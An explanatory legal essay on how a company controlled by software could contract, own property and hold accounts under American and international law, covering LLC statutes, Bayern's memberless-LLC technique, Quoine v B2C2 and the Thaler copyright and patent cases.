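# What a company controlled by an algorithm could do in law

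## What does it mean for an algorithm to use a company's legal powers?

An algorithm-controlled company is a business in which software makes the decisions, with no human approving them case by case. It can otherwise be an ordinary company that has a name on a state register, signs contracts, holds property and can be sued. American law professors have argued since the mid-2010s about whether existing statutes allow such a company and what it could do. Most of that argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of business that runs mainly on a private contract called the operating agreement. The owners of an LLC are its members, and a manager is whoever the agreement puts in charge of its business.

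A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons (lawyers call them natural persons), and so are corporations and LLCs, which exist because a statute provides for them and are usually called "entities". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) traces the legal personhood of organizations from medieval guilds and church institutions to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century, and says it allowed an enterprise to continue when its people changed and allowed those people to limit their risk.

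Software is not a legal actor. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) classes algorithms as property and says that ships, animals, trees and trademarks are not legal actors either. A program therefore cannot own anything, and its decisions alone do not bind anyone. However well it runs a business, it has the same legal status as the computer it runs on. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), no AI system has yet received legal personhood.

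### Capacity, authority and attribution

A company buying a warehouse needs capacity, which means that the law allows an entity of its type to buy land. Whoever agrees to the deal needs authority, the power to bind this particular company. A trainee who signs for the warehouse probably lacks authority, even though the company has capacity. The purchase also requires attribution, a rule that treats the signature, and whatever the signatory knew or intended, as the company's own. A company has no body or mind, so everything it does depends on attribution.

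*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a case in which Air Canada argued in its defence that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. The chatbot had no legal existence apart from the airline, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

An algorithm that runs a company is in the same position as that chatbot, but has far more to decide. Since the legal capacity belongs to the company and the algorithm makes the decisions, some legal rule has to connect those decisions to the company.

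### Where the powers come from

Legal capacity is the easy part of the question, because legislatures grant corporations a broad set of powers. Section 122 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lists 18 powers that every corporation has "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation", its founding document. A corporation can sue and be sued, buy and sell property of any kind, make contracts, borrow, lend, give to charity, appoint officers and agents, and set up or manage other corporations. Section 126 bars a corporation formed under this law from taking deposits or issuing notes that circulate as money. Under section 124, a transaction is not invalid merely because it exceeds the corporation's powers. A stockholder, the corporation itself or the state's Attorney General can raise the lack of power in certain proceedings, but the other party to a sale cannot use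 it simply to escape a bad bargain.

LLC statutes grant much the same powers in fewer words. Section 18-106 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets an LLC carry on any lawful activity except banking, for profit or not, and gives it "all the powers and privileges granted by this chapter or by any other law", plus any that its operating agreement adds. The West Virginia Code's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act*, one state's version of a model statute, gives an LLC "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever its business needs, unless its founding articles provide otherwise.

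All these clauses give the powers to the company, and none makes a power depend on who or what decided to use it.

The rules on authority are more restrictive. By default, a board of directors is in charge of a Delaware corporation, and section 122 makes any delegation to officers or agents subject to that rule. In an LLC, under section 18-402 of the Delaware Code, the members manage the business and each member or manager can bind it. A manager must be a "person", and the statute's long list of persons includes natural persons, partnerships, trusts, estates, corporations and governments, but not software. The clause that lets a manager delegate powers also refers to other "persons". On that wording, a program cannot be the manager of a Delaware LLC in the statutory sense. But the rules on who manages an LLC and who can bind it apply "unless otherwise provided" in the operating agreement,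 which leaves a good deal of room for other arrangements.

### How an operating agreement can adopt a program's decisions

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, considered how software could hold wealth. Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend funds without a bank account in anyone's name, so a program could control wealth without legally owning anything. An LLC could give the program the legal form it lacks, and on Bayern's reading this would not require new legislation. A 2026 Delaware draft bill would create a dedicated entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

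An operating agreement is already a set of instructions for what the company does when certain things happen. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, gives the example of owners whose pay depends on a complex formula. Software calculates the amount, perhaps without any human following the details, and the result is enforceable under the agreement. If an agreement can adopt a program's output as the amount the company owes, it can also adopt one as the company's decision to rent an office or sue a supplier. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. In effect, private parties write their own rule for which decisions are attributed to the company.

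The system has to be verifiable, meaning a court can establish what its output was. It does not have to be intelligent, so a simple escrow program would qualify, and so would a far more capable AI.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC that its members manage, and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions a specified software system determines.
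3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

Step 2 makes the program's output count as the company's decision, which the company carries out with powers the statute has already given it. Step 3 makes the company the owner of the software that runs it. If the LLC sold a copy, the buyer would get the code but not the legal powers, which stay with the LLC.

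Nobody now objects to step 1, although lawyers once regarded the one-owner company as a loophole too. Step 3 is routine. One could use the legal scholar Lauren Scholz's work to argue against step 2, on the ground that an agreement deferring to an algorithm is too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can add as much detail as the case needs. That seems right for a program with a narrow task, but less obviously so for a system whose behaviour nobody can describe in advance. Even then, a court would only have to establish what the system had decided.

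Scholars mainly dispute step 4, because they disagree about whether an LLC can last without members. Bayern reads the 90-day limit in the revised uniform act and the 180-day limit in New York's statute as defaults that an operating agreement can change. Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let a company without members continue.

Bayern also describes a way to avoid the problem. The founder sets up two LLCs with the same kind of operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has one member, which also fits Delaware's definition of an LLC as having "1 or more members". LoPucki, who doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies, accepts that this version works and calls the pair a "dyad".

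Putting an algorithm in control of a company appeals to founders because it lets them make a promise they cannot take back. In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern imagines a donor who trusts fixed criteria more than future trustees, and a publisher who wants authors to know that an independent algorithm will decide who may reuse their work.

### Which powers the algorithm gains

Bayern's claim about personhood is deliberately thin. A legal person, on his definition, is anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty, a power or another of the basic legal relations that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld catalogued in the early twentieth century. One such relation is enough; different legal persons can hold different sets. Bayern lists the capacities that matter for private law, the law of everyday dealings between people and businesses:

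- making contracts and owning property
- suing and being sued
- acting as a principal (someone for whom another person acts) or as a legal agent (the person who does the acting)
- joining a general partnership
- holding shares in a corporation

Constitutional rights are absent on purpose. Bayern treats them as a matter of constitutional interpretation that has no bearing on whether the technique works.

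LoPucki's list of a company's legal powers and rights includes property and contracts, as well as privacy, representation by a lawyer, freedom from unreasonable search and seizure, equal protection of the laws, free speech, and spending on political campaigns. For most of the items beyond property and contracts, he cites Supreme Court decisions about conventional corporations, from an 1886 railroad case on equal protection to the 2010 *Citizens United* ruling on campaign money. People ran all of those corporations. The list does not settle whether the same reasoning covers a company with no human decision-maker, which is a separate question for each right.

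LoPucki and Bayern also differ in emphasis about whose rights these are. LoPucki, who sees a grave danger where Bayern sees little, writes that the entity's rights become "effectively rights of the algorithm". Bayern emphasizes the formal position that a robot cannot hold title to a house in its own name but can "inhabit" an LLC that holds the title. Neither thinks that the software itself becomes a legal person. The algorithm also cannot use a company to exercise rights that no company has, such as the right to vote in an election or to marry.

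### Three ways to put software in charge

Many companies will let software guide their decisions without any of this drafting. In the mildest arrangement, the software advises a human manager. It might recommend a supplier, for example, but the manager considers the recommendation and makes the decision, which binds the company under the usual rules.

A company can also keep human managers who follow the software. A manager may still formally make the decisions but approve whatever the program produces, or hand over the passwords and stop checking what it does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who uses a team of AI agents, software that pursues goals by taking actions on its own, instead of human staff. After the founder's first instructions, the agents work without human oversight. The founder can still have full legal authority over the company, but the paper treats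 how far the law could hold the founder liable for the agents' actions as an open problem. Section 18-406 of the Delaware Code protects managers who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from other people with relevant expertise. A program is not a "person" under the statute, so a manager who followed one blindly might also have trouble claiming that protection.

Finally, the governing document can let the software make the decision itself, as in Bayern's technique. No human acts on the program's output, so the operating agreement alone must make that output count as the company's act. LoPucki reserves the term "algorithmic entity" for a stricter case, in which the algorithm makes the entity's decisions without human participation and the human who created it can no longer modify it. An LLC whose founder could still rewrite the program would fall outside his definition,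 even if the founder never did so and the program ran the business from day to day.

In practice these arrangements overlap. Bayern points out that an LLC with a single cooperative member who leaves the software alone behaves almost exactly like one with no members. So does an LLC with thousands of members who can act only by unanimous vote. The company has the same capacities under every arrangement, because the statute gives them to the entity. The arrangements differ in who has authority to use those capacities and in which human, if any, a court could hold accountable.

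### The storage company

An online storage business shows how an algorithm could combine a company's legal powers. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, sketched an early version, a file-hosting service that customers pay in bitcoin, starting with enough for 24 hours of hosting and one download. If a customer's balance turns negative, the service stops downloads and eventually deletes the file. The program uses its revenue to rent server space, and it starts copies of itself on other hosts. Maxwell also imagined the program ordering the paperwork for a corporation through web forms, so that a legal entity would own its assets. Bayern and colleagues use a similar example, a service that buys its capacity from providers such as Amazon or Oracle.

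Suppose an LLC runs that service, and its operating agreement leaves every decision to the algorithm. A customer uploads a large archive, and the algorithm determines that the company needs more space and accepts a provider's offer. The operating agreement makes that output the LLC's decision. If the resulting contract is valid, the LLC is the party to it and owes the bill. The algorithm has no debts or property, and the LLC could replace it without becoming a different company.

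Even a company controlled by an algorithm would need a few people. Section 18-201 of the Delaware Code requires an authorised person to execute the certificate that brings an LLC into existence. The company must also keep a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers, and must give that agent the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive the agent's messages. If the company fails to name a contact, the agent may resign, and the company then has 30 days to find another agent before it loses its certificate. The contact can be an employee and does not need any say in the business.

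## Can the company make binding contracts?

When the storage company's algorithm accepts a provider's offer of server space, the company and the provider will usually have a binding contract. Since about 2000, American law has had rules for contracts that no human reads, and these rules apply regardless of how capable the software is. Disputes are harder to resolve, because the outcome often depends on what a party knew or intended, and a company run by software may have nobody whose mind a court could examine.

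The entity statutes give the company the capacity to contract. Someone challenging a contract could still dispute whether the algorithm's act counts as the company's, or whose knowledge and intent matter when a deal goes wrong.

### Contracts that no human reads

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that a national body of law commissioners recommended to the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers automated transactions, in which at least one side has no person reviewing the messages in the ordinary course of business. Its drafters gave the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer, which accepts the order and processes the shipment. The storage company would buy server space in much the same way.

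Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), the two sides' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as a customer who clicks a button knowing that this will complete the purchase. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Automated transaction* section adds that ordinary contract law determines the terms. Section 14 therefore removes the objection that no human was involved, but the contract can still be challenged on any other ground, such as fraud or illegality. The Act applies to sales and leases of goods, so it would cover contracts for hard drives as well as server space.

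Congress passed a similar rule in 2000 in the E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*), which applies to transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including those in New York. Under the Act, a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is legally attributable. The Act also does not require private suppliers to accept electronic records, so a cautious supplier can insist on paper and a human signature.

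A smaller problem is how the company signs. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, an electronic signature is a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts with the intent to sign. "Person" includes an LLC but not a program, so the signature has to be the company's. According to the drafters' comment, a customer who clicks "I agree" adopts the website's process, and that adoption shows the intent to sign. A company could argue that it adopted its software's signing process once, in its operating agreement, and doesn't need a new intent for each deal.

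### Why the software is not a legal agent

The term "electronic agent" is misleading, because in the law of agency an agent has to be a person. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American case law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, a computer program is a tool of the people who use it and can be neither an agent nor a principal. Agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control, and owes the other loyalty. A program cannot take on duties or pay damages for breaking them. The official comment to the 1999 Act also describes an electronic agent as a tool, and makes whoever uses it generally responsible for the results.

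Treating software as its user's tool works well for a bookseller with a website. It is stranger when an algorithm controls the company, because the tool then decides what its user will do. There may be no other legal person involved, so the user has to be the company, but a company cannot start using a tool until someone acts for it.

When the founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, that one human act connects the company to every later contract, so the program never has to be anyone's legal agent. Bayern, in *Business Law Beyond Business*, gives the extreme example of a dog that could control an LLC if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. The dog would have no legal authority. Its behaviour would be an event to which the agreement attached a consequence, and the same is true of a program's output.

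The weakness of this solution is that suppliers do not normally see a company's operating agreement. Suppose the agreement adopts the program's orders only up to $50,000, and the program places one for $300,000. Under the agreement, that order is not the company's act. The supplier would probably turn to apparent authority, the rule that binds a company when it has led an outsider reasonably to believe that someone could act for it. The Restatement's definition extends to "an agent or other actor", and a supplier could argue that software is such an actor, although the comment on computer programs weighs against this. More simply, the supplier could argue that a company that connects software to an ordering account, and then pays for its orders month after month, has itself indicated by its conduct that it stands behind them.

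*Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* (The Innovation Attorney), a practising lawyer's commentary on the 2026 draft bill, reaches a similar result for the AIC. If a monitoring system failed silently and let through a contract beyond the AI's limits, apparent authority would probably still bind the company to a counterparty who could not have known. The commentary applies agency rules directly to the AI without addressing the Restatement's objection. It also reports, from the lawyer's three decades of drafting Delaware agreements, that disputes about authority depend on internal documents and never on the certificate filed with the state. For an algorithm-controlled company, the important text would be the clause that adopts the program's output.

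Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a case from British Columbia, supports attribution but is weaker authority on contracts than it may seem. When Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, the airline's chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied). It did not hold that the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. It was also a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind courts.

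### The UNCITRAL rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more explicit set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. The Model Law has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for lawmakers.

Article 5 of the Model Law protects a contract from challenge solely because no human reviewed it, and article 6 protects a contract from challenge solely because its terms are in computer code. Article 6 would help the kind of storage service that Bayern and colleagues imagine, whose customer contracts describe the service entirely by what its algorithms can and cannot do. The Model Law covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems whose output nobody can predict exactly, as is common with AI.

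Article 7, on attribution, lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an output is. If they have not, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if that person did not know what the system was doing. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the type of contract and usual practice in the trade.

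Most of these factors point to the storage company as the user, since it deploys the software and takes the profit. Control may not, because if the founder can still rewrite the program, a supplier might argue that the founder is the real user. But the guide leaves the law of agency in place and allows for someone using a system on another's behalf, so the contract could still be the company's.

An unexpected output is no reason to deny attribution. Under article 10, a party also cannot excuse a breach of the law by saying it used an automated system, and the guide extends this to breaches of contract. The drafters did not use the word "decision" for what a system does, to avoid implying that it has a will.

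When UNCITRAL was drafting its rules, automated contracting was mostly used for routine, low-risk deals, but the drafters expected AI to negotiate more complex terms in time. *Superintelligence and Law* describes AI agents that buy market data, negotiate patent licences and sign non-disclosure agreements. The more a deal depends on negotiation, the more likely it is that someone will later ask what each side knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The drafters dropped the rule because national laws vary so much, and left the problem to judges.

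### Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision on contracts made by software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that keeps offers to buy and sell open so that others can always deal. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

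B2C2's software normally based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. In case there were none, Boonen programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its own quoting program, which then stopped placing new orders. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price.

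B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 could not fairly exploit. At common law in Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A more flexible rule in equity, the branch of law concerned with fairness, lets a court set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew the trades were taking place.

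The majority reasoned that because a deterministic program does only what someone has programmed it to do, the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They would also have counted anything that he, or whoever was running the software, learned before the trades. Otherwise a trader could discover the other side's error and leave the program running.

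The trial judge found that Boonen had thought trades at the fallback price unlikely and had set it mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. That finding defeated the claim of mistake. The majority added that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract, since both sides' programs had arrived at the price as programmed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a contract rather than its terms. Quoine was liable for cancelling the trades.

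Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. Any human trader who saw those prices would have realised that something had broken, and Boonen had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have believed if told the actual circumstances. If that person would have believed there had been a fundamental error, he thought a court should be able to undo the trades, provided that no third party had acquired an interest in the meantime. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered such a test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms.

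### Software that nobody wrote for the deal

The majority's test works only for a program whose behaviour someone chose. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop to deal with a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

Suppose the storage company runs on a general-purpose AI model. The model's developers trained it for many uses, never thought about hard drives or this supplier, and do not act for the company. The founder wrote the operating agreement and some instructions, and then left. Nobody has supervised the software since, so nobody could learn of a supplier's mistake before the company took advantage of it. A court that applied the Quoine test literally might find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, in which case the company would keep what it gained from the mistake.

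The legal scholars Low and Mik had raised a related objection to the trial decision, that automated traders could escape the law of mistake entirely because they never know about their contracts. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not the particular one. That is a fair answer for a fallback price that somebody typed in, but much less convincing for behaviour that emerged in training or that the system learned from its later deals.

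The test could still work if it asked what the founder knew about the system when putting it in charge. A founder who had seen the software exploit suppliers' pricing errors in trials, and deployed it anyway, would be in nearly the same position as a programmer who had written it to do so. This approach is close to the rule that UNCITRAL considered, but it becomes less useful as the software changes over the years.

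A court could also examine the software's logs, which might show that it had identified a price as a typing error and then accepted the offer at once. An operating agreement can make the acceptance the company's act without making the logged information the company's knowledge, although it seems natural to attribute both to the company. The log may also be a poor guide to what produced the output. The Delaware draft would deal with the problem through statutory presumptions of knowledge and intent.

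Mance's approach needs none of this, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have realised. It works the same way for a fixed rule and a trained model, so it better suits a company with no humans in charge. But it makes contracts somewhat less certain, since a deal that both programs had completed could still be undone.

American courts may find this easier than the Singapore judges did. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can escape a contract over its own mistake about a basic assumption if it did not bear the risk of that mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. The other side need not have actually known. But the mistaken party must have held a false belief, and it is not obvious that a company run by software holds beliefs. The comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* do not resolve this, although its drafters foresaw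 programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

### An order for ten times too many drives

Suppose the storage company needs 100 hard drives and its algorithm orders 1,000 from a wholesaler, whose own system accepts. Section 14 allows the two systems to form the contract, and the operating agreement makes the order the company's act. The company owes the price of 1,000 drives unless it can get out of the contract.

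The outcome could depend on what went wrong. If the software correctly calculated that the company needed 100 drives but a fault in the connection added a zero, the order misstates a term, as if a human buyer had mistyped the quantity. If the software instead misread the inventory and calculated that the company needed 1,000, the order matches the calculation, and on the reasoning in Quoine the error concerns only the company's motive for buying. Singapore's common law would give no relief for that error even if the wholesaler had noticed it, although the court left open whether the equitable rule might reach further.

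Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can leave out when they adopt the rest, avoids this distinction. Under it, the wholesaler could not rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. UNCITRAL intends the article to cover programming errors, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but still act unexpectedly.

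A wholesaler that ships thousands of drives a day would have no reason to query the order, but one that had sold this customer about 100 drives a month for two years might. The company could find its own side of the test harder to meet, because the more often its software is known to place wild orders, the harder it is to call another one unexpected. It also could not use the separate rule on input errors in the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, because that rule covers natural persons who make a mistake while dealing with an automated system.

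The two businesses could also settle the matter in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses for this purpose, from a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the working draft of 28 May 2026. (It adopted separate model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts.) Under the draft's validity clause, neither party may challenge a contract solely because no authorised human supervised the system. According to the commentary, however, a clause cannot by itself determine whether a contract is legally valid.

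The draft also offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the drive order shows how far apart they are:

| What the definition compares the action with | Would the order for 1,000 drives be unexpected? |
|---|---|
| Limits or purposes set out in the parties' contract | Yes, if the contract capped each order at, say, 200 drives |
| What the parties could reasonably expect of that system | Arguable, and dependent on the system's record |
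| Parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, if the company had told its software to buy only what it needed for a month |

The last definition favors the buyer, because the wholesaler may never have seen the buyer's instructions. A wholesaler would be better off asking for a cap in the contract.

Another clause in the draft lets the parties list the systems each may use. In one version, a party that uses an unlisted system is responsible for whatever that system does, must compensate the other side for any loss and, if the parties choose, cannot argue in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. An algorithm-controlled company could become liable in this way without any human noticing if its software updated or replaced itself and the new version was not on the list.

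The company may also take longer to notice a mistake. People at both Quoine and B2C2 saw within a day that something had gone wrong. The storage company may have nobody checking for errors, and if its algorithm misses one, the company may accept delivery and pay the bill, which would make the contract much harder to undo. The founder's best precaution is to put a spending limit in the operating agreement and tell suppliers about it. A wholesaler that knows of the limit cannot reasonably believe that a larger order has the company's authority.

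## Can it own property and hold accounts?

Under the entity statutes, an algorithm-controlled company can own nearly everything that other companies can. It can keep a server or a bitcoin key by itself, but it can have a bank balance only if a bank agrees to deal with it. Copyrights and patents are harder still to obtain. The company can own them, but under United States law a human must have created the work or invention.

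### Land and goods

Suppose the storage company buys a small building for its servers. The seller signs a deed naming the LLC as the new owner, and the county's recorder of deeds files it. The recorder checks the form of the document, such as the names, the description of the land and the notary's certificate, but does not investigate who runs the LLC. Bayern says that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates at this stage, so a deed in a robot's own name might go unnoticed. But a deed to a buyer that does not exist in law generally transfers nothing, even if the county files it.

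The company could buy a building more easily than it could sell one. The buyer usually does not sign the deed, so the company could acquire the building without a human signing on its behalf. To sell, the company has to sign the deed, and in practice a human has to do this before a notary. The company could authorise a lawyer to sign. A title insurer would probably want to see the operating agreement first, and this may be the first time anyone outside the company learns that an algorithm controls it.

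Sellers are used to buyers they cannot identify. LoPucki cites a 2015 newspaper investigation that found shell companies made three-quarters of property purchases above $5 million in Los Angeles over three years, and about 55% in New York. People presumably controlled those companies, but the land records would look much the same if software had controlled them.

Most goods have no public register. The storage company would normally own its hard drives once the supplier delivers them, and it can pay someone to plug them in. Bayern gives the example of software that runs a network of vending machines by paying people to install and restock them. If the company keeps its drives in someone else's data centre, it still owns them, but the centre's staff can disconnect them, and the contract may let the centre keep them until the company pays its bills.

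### Bank accounts and securities

A company with money in the bank has a claim against the bank, under a contract that the bank chose to make, rather than ownership of particular banknotes. An LLC has the capacity to make this contract, and Bayern includes opening a bank account among the things that even a memberless LLC could do, but this capacity does not give it a right to an account. An American bank can generally turn a business away because it looks too risky or too strange, and can close an account later under the terms of the contract. In France, if a company based there has no account and a bank refuses to open one, the central bank can designate a bank that must provide it.

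Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States must identify their customers. Since 2018, when a company opens an account, banks have generally also had to record a human being who has significant responsibility for running it. LoPucki notes that an algorithm-controlled company could hire people to open accounts, but an employee who only filled in the forms could not truthfully claim that responsibility.

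Once the company has an account, software can send payments from it, as payroll programs already do. Getting and keeping the account is harder. A bank that discovered nobody was supervising the payments might well close it.

Securities raise the same problem. A company usually buys shares and bonds through a broker, which holds them for its customer, so the company needs a brokerage account. It can sometimes appear directly in the issuer's own register instead, but then it has to satisfy whoever keeps that register. (Shares can also give the company control of other companies, which is a separate power.)

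### Cryptocurrency and data

From the company's first day, its software can receive and spend bitcoin without a bank or anyone else having to accept the company as a customer. To spend bitcoin, a holder needs a private key, a secret number that a program can generate for itself. As Bayern explains, the computers in the network maintain a shared record of transactions, which prevents a holder from spending the same coins twice.

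Anyone with the key can move the coins, even though the company owns them. A founder who kept a copy could empty the wallet years after leaving the company. The company could sue to recover the coins, but the network would not reverse the transfer. A careful founder would have the software generate new keys and move the money after the handover. The company can also lose its money if the only copy of the key is on a server that fails.

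A company can hold a bitcoin wallet without anyone else's agreement, but it can pay only those who accept bitcoin. Bayern's self-supporting program therefore works only so long as its customers and suppliers do. The storage company would also owe taxes and state fees in dollars, so it would need an exchange or a paid intermediary to convert its money. Tokens tied to the dollar avoid swings in price, but the companies that issue them can usually freeze them, so the storage company would again depend on an institution that could block its payments.

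The company's rights over data are the least settled of its property rights, because American law recognises no general ownership of facts. The storage company does not come to own its customers' archives by storing them. It does control its own records, such as how often each model of drive fails, but mainly because it can keep others out of its systems and require customers to promise not to copy what they see. European Union law goes further and protects the contents of a database when someone has invested substantially in collecting them. That right does not require a human author, so a company run by software could perhaps hold it if the company was formed in a member state and had a base in the EU.

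### Copyright needs a human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), holding that a human being must be the original author of any work the Copyright Act protects.

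The Act does not define "author", so the court looked at what its other provisions imply about authors. A copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the author must be able to own property. It normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a surviving spouse and children. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners.

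A company can own property and sign documents, which the Creativity Machine could not do. But the court did not treat any of the attributes the machine lacked as essential to authorship. It noted that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law did not let them own their copyrights. The court relied instead on the Copyright Act as a whole, which it found made sense only if authors were human.

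Thaler's best argument was that corporations already count as authors. When an employee creates something as part of the job, it is a "work made for hire", and under the Act the employer is "considered the author". Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee. The court replied that the word "considered" means the rights in a work created by a human pass instantly to the employer. If no human created the work, there are no rights to pass on. The storage company therefore cannot get a copyright by treating its software as an employee.

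The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place, but the Court could still take up the question in another case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit did not decide this, since he had not raised it before the U.S. Copyright Office in time. A founder could still try the argument, but the Office's current position is unhelpful. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office concluded that copyright covers AI output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements. Writing prompts is not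 enough, but a person can meet the test by creatively arranging or changing the output, or by putting in work of their own that remains visible in it.

Jason Allen is testing that position in a federal court in Colorado. He used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with Midjourney, an image generator, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's litigation. In a January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) maintained that the image Midjourney produced is not copyrightable and described Allen's later edits as modest. The case was still undecided in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. A win for Allen may not help the storage company much, because he chose among images and kept refining them, whereas a founder who wrote general instructions years ago has had no say in any particular picture.

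The company could still sell advertisements, help pages and computer code that its software produced. But if no human contributed any expression to a work, other people could copy it. The company could use a contract to forbid its customers from copying the work, although the contract would not bind a stranger who found a copy.

Britain took a different approach in 1988, when it extended copyright to computer-generated works with no human author. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author. An algorithm-controlled company could argue that it made those arrangements because it paid for the software and the servers, though the founder might make the same claim.

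### Patents need a human inventor

Thaler lost his American patent case too. He had named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor, but the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patent cases held that "individual" means a human being. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2022) explains that "person" could include a corporation, so the Act needed a narrower word for inventors. Under the ruling, therefore, neither the company nor its software can be an inventor. The court also found no sign that Congress had meant to depart from the word's ordinary meaning, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear that appeal in 2023.

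A company can still own a patent if a human inventor transfers it, which is how most employers get theirs. The hard question is how much the human must have done. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced 2024 guidance that had assessed a person's contribution to an AI-assisted invention with a test designed for joint inventors. The new guidance drops that test where only one human is involved, because software is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. It compares AI to laboratory equipment and applies the ordinary standard of conception, which requires a human to have had in mind a specific and complete solution, "not just a general goal or research plan".

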